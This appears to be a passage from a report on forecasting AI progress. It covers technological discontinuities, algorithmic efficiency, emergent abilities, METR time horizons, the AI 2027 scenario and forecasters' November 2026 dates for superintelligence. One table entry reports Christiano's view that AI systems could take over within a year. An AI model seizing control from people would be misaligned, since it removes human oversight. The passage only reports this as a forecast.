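If AI efficiency triples every year, a thousandfold gain equals 6.3 years of normal progress. In a technology that normally improves by 3% a year, a tenfold gain equals 78 years. Large discontinuities are therefore much easier to produce in slow fields than in a fast one like AI, where a ten-year jump takes a 59,000-fold gain and a hundred-year jump takes a gain of about 5 × 10^47. But a three-year jump in AI could still matter more than a hundred-year jump in bridge building.

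### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three colleagues extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 fields. The researchers started with about ninety suggested inventions that might have caused a jump, some of which they collected by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). For each case, they looked for a measurable quantity with a long record and compared every new data point with the earlier rate of progress. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

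Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Some of these jumps rest on poor data. Two early cotton gins seem to have gained over a thousand years each, but perhaps only because so little is known about the machines before them. The researchers therefore also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a hundred years that passed this test, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces these jumps to ten events. Five of the clearest cases are:

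| Event | What improved | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
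| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

AI Impacts found jumps in 53% of its 38 trends, but that figure is a poor guide to technology in general because the researchers looked for trends with jumps. If the 38 were the most likely to have jumps out of 380 trends, and the other 342 had none, the true share would be 5%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound, though it followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them.

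The result also depends on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were more cost-effective. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest ones still standing. The assumed shape of the trend matters too. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already getting steeper.

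Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Of 16 such trends, 13 had a jump of more than ten years' progress. Of six measures of how well a product did its whole job, two had a jump that large, and none had a jump of more than a hundred years' progress. General capability is more like doing a whole job than like a single feature, which is a weak reason to expect smaller jumps in it.

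A forecast based on these counts depends heavily on whether the unit is years, which Davidson used when he counted years without success, or new data points. The trends averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years, which gives a 0.1% chance per year. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, so a field that sets about seven records a year, as AI recently has, would have about a 10% chance per year, roughly a hundred times the first estimate.

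AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI. Ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the network that began the shift to learned vision in 2012, was not a jump of that size either, although the earlier trend consisted of only two years of competition results. Neither result rules out jumps of several years, which would be large in a field as fast as AI.

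### How quickly training methods improve

Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems found that algorithmic improvements tended to be "incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years" (quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). She suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

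Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard texts. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the best-known invention in modern AI. They estimated that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, a discontinuity equal to about 1.9 years of progress at that rate. The interval for this factor is 3.3 to 45.7, or from a little over one year of progress to nearly four.

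This method can't show how uneven progress was overall, because Ho and colleagues assumed a steady exponential rate in their statistical model. They acknowledge that the method is unreliable over short periods and that experiments are better for measuring single inventions.

The rate is also in doubt. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess there, which also covers the later stages of training, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A thousandfold jump would equal three years of progress at his best guess, ten years at the low end and less than two at the high end.

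Much of the gain came from better data instead of better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of training recipes and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Work on scraping and filtering text tends to produce many small steps. Patel and Han caution that small models benefit most from careful filtering, and that better methods may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible.

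### Inventions whose benefit grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, made a 7.9-fold difference. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold.

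Their explanation for most of the gap is that some inventions help more as training runs get larger. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted the loss L with the curve

L − 1.9 = A / C^α.

Here C is the computation used, 1.9 is the lowest loss they thought possible on this text, and A and α are constants for each type of network. They found α to be 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a transformer gets ten times as much computation, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match it. The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in scale. In the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, and they estimate it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

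The other invention of this kind was a better way to divide computation between enlarging a model and training it on more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised increasing model size much faster than training data, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. The correction makes little difference to modest training runs but more to very large ones.

Extrapolating these results to about 10^22 operations, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better division of computation 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two account for 88% of the total.

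A smooth trend therefore doesn't prove that researchers are making a steady stream of discoveries. One invention can produce years of measured progress as companies build larger computers. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of ever larger models gains 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs but none over ordinary transformers. Such a breakthrough would start as a modest improvement and become a large one over several years. Christiano expects a similarly gradual path, but because weaker versions come first, whereas here the first version is already the finished idea.

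The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest test models had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, a hundred thousand times less than the scale of the estimate. A 25% change in the gap between the two values of α can move the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Better settings might also have improved the LSTM. In all these variants, the two inventions still account for most of the gain. Other inventions may also help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this was true of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

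### Spotting a breakthrough in a small experiment

Inventions like the transformer are easy to miss in a small laboratory. Suppose a new learning method is only 80% as efficient as the existing one at 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in scale. At 10^24 operations it would be about 150 times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale would drop it. A laboratory could also adopt a method that does well in small tests but falls behind at larger scales, as VeLO did on models with more than 500 million weights.

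Researchers can reduce both risks by testing at several sizes and looking at how the advantage changes, but only if they tune every model carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million weights and tried many combinations of settings at each size. They found no dependable relation between size and loss with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. About 8% of the settings came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28% for models with 134 million weights. A new method can therefore beat an old one in a comparison of small models just because its inventors tuned it more. Lourie and colleagues are still optimistic about small experiments, because their smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, but they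 warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate far.

The same property could also produce a sudden jump. Forethought points out that a method worth threefold today might be worth a hundredfold if researchers find it only when computers are much larger. At a normal rate of threefold a year, the delay would turn a one-year jump into a 4.2-year jump. Forethought adds that researchers might not overlook such a method for long, because its advantage gets easier to see as computers grow. For example, even a badly built transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. This objection might not apply to Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm if finding it takes a new idea that larger computers don't make easier to discover.

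A shortage of computers might also delay the gains from a better algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training computation allows. A leap in algorithms would then bring no comparable leap in capability until companies had built the data centres to use it. This weakens the premise that the necessary computers already exist, unless the new method needs far less computation than current ones, as the one Byrnes imagines does.

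### Reasoning models as a recent test

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and AI has improved faster since then. Researchers can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to check whether this was a jump or a change of pace. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

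Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting ordinary models from March 2023 to February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. Ordinary models gained about 6 points a year and reasoning models 14. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and the line for ordinary models was at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

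By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older trend would have been, a lead of nearly three years. The initial jump accounted for about a quarter of that lead, or nine months, and the steeper slope accounted for the rest. A forecaster who watched only for jumps would have missed most of the change. AI Impacts found the same combination in superconductors, where the record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

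Even the nine months are uncertain, because Epoch's 90% ranges for the two lines overlap. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the index, found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and says that several models without built-in reasoning were already on it. If that is right, reasoning models continued an acceleration that had begun for some other reason, and there may have been no jump.

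Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later results. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons (the length of task models can complete) and a collection of mathematics tests, but other accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. The speed-up may therefore be less general than it appears from the ECI.

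GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump. It scored 126 points in March 2023, 13 more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months later. Mantell and Stewart report that it then led the index for about a year, while no other model up to July 2026 had led for much more than three months. The current index cannot give the size of this jump in years, because it starts in 2023 and has no earlier trend for comparison.

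### Scores that make smooth progress look abrupt

A score can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of them must be right, and the model's chance of getting a step right is the same each time and does not depend on the other steps. The chance of completing the task is the step accuracy multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
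|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between 50% and 70%, but a count of finished tasks barely shows it. The model then seems to learn the task all at once between 80% and 95%.

This effect is at the centre of a dispute about large language models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that their examples included multi-step reasoning. Many people took this as a sign that nobody could forecast what larger models would do. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, produced sharp jumps, while the same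 models improved predictably with scale on smoother measures.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% in the second-largest version to 80% in the largest, but the jump is smaller when scored by digit instead of by whole answer. If each answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each of them right, accuracy per digit rose from at most 46% to 93%, which is still a large improvement for a model 13 times the size.

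The change still matters to people who need the whole task done, even if a different score shows smoother progress. An employer has little use for an agent that finishes 11% of its jobs but may reorganise a department around one that finishes 90%. Smoother scores are useful because they give earlier warning. A forecaster who tracked the accuracy of single steps would see the improvement coming while the success rate for whole tasks was still close to zero.

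Some jumps still appear when accuracy is replaced with a smoother measure. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models during training and scored them on multiple-choice questions by accuracy and by two smooth measures, including the probability they gave to the right answer. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level. In this account, an ability depends on reaching that loss, which a model can do through more data or longer training as well as greater size.

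Chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting weights can split into two groups, one that performs a task well and one that fails, even on a smooth measure. Larger models are more often in the successful group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tests on models with 14 to 410 million weights, trained from ten different starting points at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task, and the timing varied between runs. Each run can therefore jump, much as Kirsch and colleagues' networks either memorised their tasks or learned a general method, while the average over many runs rises smoothly. A company that trains one very large model has only a single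 run, so it may see a jump that the average would not show.

Researchers have had some success predicting such abilities. One approach is to predict the loss and then work out what a model with that loss can do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers have extrapolated losses to about twenty times the training computation. It also reports that, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, a measure closely related to loss had a correlation of about −0.95 with scores. Another approach is to fine-tune small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and then estimate the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning.

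Results for individual tasks are less dependable. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve regularly with scale. Both approaches also require a test for the ability, and fine-tuning helps only if small models can learn at least some of it. A forecaster could predict the next model's loss almost exactly and still not know whether the model will have an ability that nobody has thought to test.

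## Extrapolating trends and writing scenarios

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to plot its past performance on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a steady percentage makes a straight line, and extend the line. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now do the same with the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and many current predictions of when superintelligence will arrive start from that trend. How far these predictions can be trusted depends on how fast the error grows as the line is extended.

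### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this error and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of a cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Every year it moves by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

The shocks are independent and average zero, with variance K². Nothing pulls the cost back to its old path after a bad year, so shocks accumulate. Someone who fits an ordinary straight line instead assumes that next year's cost will be close to the line whatever happened this year.

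The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for t years ahead is today's value plus t times that estimate. Its error is

t(μ − estimated μ) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t).

The bracket on the right holds the t shocks still to come, whose sum has variance tK². The other part comes from getting the slope wrong. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by t multiplies its variance by t². The total variance is therefore

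K²(t + t²/m).

The t term would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope perfectly. The t²/m term, which comes from error in the estimated slope, is smaller than the t term until t equals m, and larger after that. With five yearly changes (m = 5), the variance is 10K² at five years, half from each term. At twenty years it is 100K², of which 80K² comes from the slope error.

Transistors fell in cost by about 39% a year, with K = 0.24 on the natural log scale. A forecaster with data on five yearly changes would predict a 12-fold fall over the next five years. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.24 × √10, or 0.76, on the log scale, a factor of about 2.1. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true fall lies between 6-fold and 26-fold. At ten years the forecast is a 148-fold fall, and the two-in-three range runs from 40-fold to 550-fold.

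To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with t much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they added one number to allow for this, the formula fitted well across all 20 years. They chose that number to match the errors, so the fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would be, though a single number could easily have failed to match all twenty horizons.

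The test favors extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had shown no clear improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares extrapolation over time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and finds the production-based forecasts only slightly better. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

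### METR's time horizon

For AI, the line that forecasters extend most often is METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their results. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^b),

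where d is the time a task takes a human expert and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The chance is 50% when d equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and it is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the two were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. The people METR timed knew little about the project beforehand, so their times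 are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

Small differences in the doubling time can change a forecast greatly. Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Starting from five hours, the first reaches 54 hours and the second reaches 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

### How the trend has moved

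In March 2025, METR first estimated that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 alone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave new estimates from a larger set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

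| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 11-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 42-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |
| METR, November 2026, from Faisal | recent models | 3.6 months | 102-fold |

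Some of this movement came from the tasks rather than the models. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest. In May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year.

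Forecasters who relied on the older trend underestimated the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress looked faster, she predicted 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Another early reading of the data, *METR Time Horizons*, included a projection in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

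A forecaster who had used Farmer and Lafond's formula would have been less surprised. They found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time gives a K of 0.92, if the relation holds for something that improves faster than any of their 53 technologies. In February 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. When Astra appeared nineteen months later, the seven-month trend predicted 6.6 hours, with a two-thirds range from 1.8 to 24 hours and a 95% range that reached about 90 hours. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, falls between the upper limits of the two ranges. The comparison is rough, since METR used different tasks, but it suggests that the speed-up was within the normal error of such a trend.

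### What the horizon leaves out

Several people have checked METR's statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, a possible bias that remains untested.

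Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive. Progress since then has been faster and on harder tasks, so the finding is no reason to dismiss it.

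A more serious doubt is whether the horizon describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this horizon with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes in their own research. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would put it about 18 months behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies, so the delay may be getting longer.

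METR's own update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The trend for checkable tasks, where developers can reward correct answers, could continue for years and still be weak evidence of progress on tasks that call for judgement.

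### New methods show up late

Extrapolation can't account for a new method until the method has affected the data. Suppose companies adopt a technique that cuts the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. Six months later, a forecaster who estimates the slope from the last 24 months has 18 months of old data and 6 of new, and so estimates a doubling time of 5.6 months. That estimate predicts 20-fold growth over the next two years, but the new trend would produce 116-fold growth. A forecaster who used only the last six months would get the slope right here, but with so little data would also mistake many lucky half-years for breakthroughs.

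In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes facing this dilemma in early 2025. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low.

Forecasts can also be wrong when they account for a new method in advance. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The actual horizon was under two and a half hours. Such training did help, but it steepened the trend over the following year instead of producing one large jump.

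Farmer and Lafond's records include some breaks in trend, which contribute to the errors they measured, so their error bars allow for new methods of the size and frequency seen in past technologies. The AI record is too short to support a similar allowance, because the arrival of reasoning models is the only clear case in Epoch AI's data of a new method changing the trend. A learning algorithm of the sort Byrnes imagines would not affect METR's trend line until somebody had built it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, recommend monitoring that can detect such breaks quickly instead of only extending trends.

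### AI 2027

A scenario can include developments that a trend line leaves out. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from 2025 to the end of 2027. They based it on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario also includes continual learning, since the leading company's model of January 2027 never finishes training.

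The early part of the story mostly continues existing trends, but the later part depends on recursive self-improvement, which nobody had data on in 2025.

The timelines model behind the scenario estimated when AI would do a top programmer's job. One version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, but allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. The idea is that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 5% less, they fit into 80 months. The data cannot yet show which figure is right, or whether doublings shorten at all.

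Critics objected that the authors had bent METR's curve upwards to reach an early date. The authors replied that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its curve, and that they had given reasons for expecting faster growth, including the recent four-month trend and help from AI in research. The reply shows that they didn't start from METR's curve, but it adds no support for the upward bend.

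In August 2025 another critic pointed out in tdo's thread that the accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. He couldn't see how any model would get there in time, and none did, so the curve was too steep. But most of the critics' alternatives were too flat. Todd reports that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, when most panel forecasters had expected that level only at the end of the year.

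Some of the doubt came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped with the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he distrusted the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version of that model released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

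In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Neither change required a new idea about how AI works. Starting from a one-hour horizon, with 2,000 working hours to a year, the old figures give a wait of 69 months and the new ones 44.

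In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, above all that nobody knows which horizon, if any, amounts to an automated coder. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) ),

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's values of u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 give 21 months. But if u is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees, the wait is 13 months, and if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, it is more than 44. Kokotajlo drew some confidence from the fact that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. That is weaker support than it seems, since he had guessed the inputs to all three himself,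 and the authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### Its score so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also grade their scenario against events, giving each measure a pace. If a measure takes 16 months to reach the level the scenario gave it after 12, its pace is 75%. In February they settled on an overall pace of about 65%. Averaging individual predictions instead of groups of predictions would have given 75% or 84%. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

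Revenue has been higher than forecast. The scenario put the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning about $65 billion. AI has sped up programmers less than forecast, partly because the authors have lowered their estimate of the starting speedup. They consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest quantitative error. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects, which has not happened.

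This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, even allowing for the authors having graded it themselves. But it mostly covers years in which extrapolating trends was enough to predict what happened. The scenario's ending depends on the feedback loop it predicts for 2027, which is only now becoming testable.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Todd points out that the scenario was a modal forecast, which follows the single most likely course, and not a median forecast, which gives the date with equal chances of being too early and too late. People often take its title for a best guess at the date. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and the other 48% to later years or never, with no more than 10% on any one of them. The mode is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median is 2029.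 For events that might take very long, the mode usually comes before the median, because the late possibilities are spread over many years.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing AI 2027 and 2028 by the time they published it. The title mentions only one year, but the full ranges were far wider. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put the 10th percentile for superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195, and Lifland put them at 2028 and 2165. Such long tails make sense if the growth of computing power and research staff slows before AI can replace the researchers, as both expected it to.

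### Current dates for superintelligence

The earlier estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can check little of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters still changed their dates within days. The table draws on Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026); Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026); Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), for the views of Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026).

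| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, on a "naive extrapolation" | AI already speeds up AI research, and the effect may compound |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | METR's estimate, and several trends that point to automated AI research in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months | Progress is on course to become very rapid very soon |
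| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | He revised his view after METR's assessment |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence unlikely in 2027 | Faster AI research need not bring skill in other fields |

The forecasts are not all of the same event, and Cotra's is an "if". Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

They also had to explain a failure of their model. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, which is their reading of METR's estimate. One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures that match this figure. Its median date for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team, is February 2027. That date relies on the few runs that matched, and if the model failed because it leaves something out, those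 runs could be wrong too. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labour almost useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later, when there is far more labour for the same number of chips.

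Tadepalli has some doubts about the estimate itself, since more computing for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. His main objection is to the step from automated AI research to general capability. People who expect that step to be slow usually argue that AI systems will lack data from other fields, and METR's evidence covers only AI research. A system that could learn an unfamiliar job from a little experience would need much less of that data. Forecasters who expect superintelligence in 2027 therefore have to assume either that the data shortage is unimportant or that automated researchers will quickly find a better way for AI to learn. Existing trends can't be used to predict when that discovery would happen.

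## Individual predictions and collections of them

When trends can't date a discovery, people often ask those who know the subject best. Three stories suggest that even they can fail to see a breakthrough coming:

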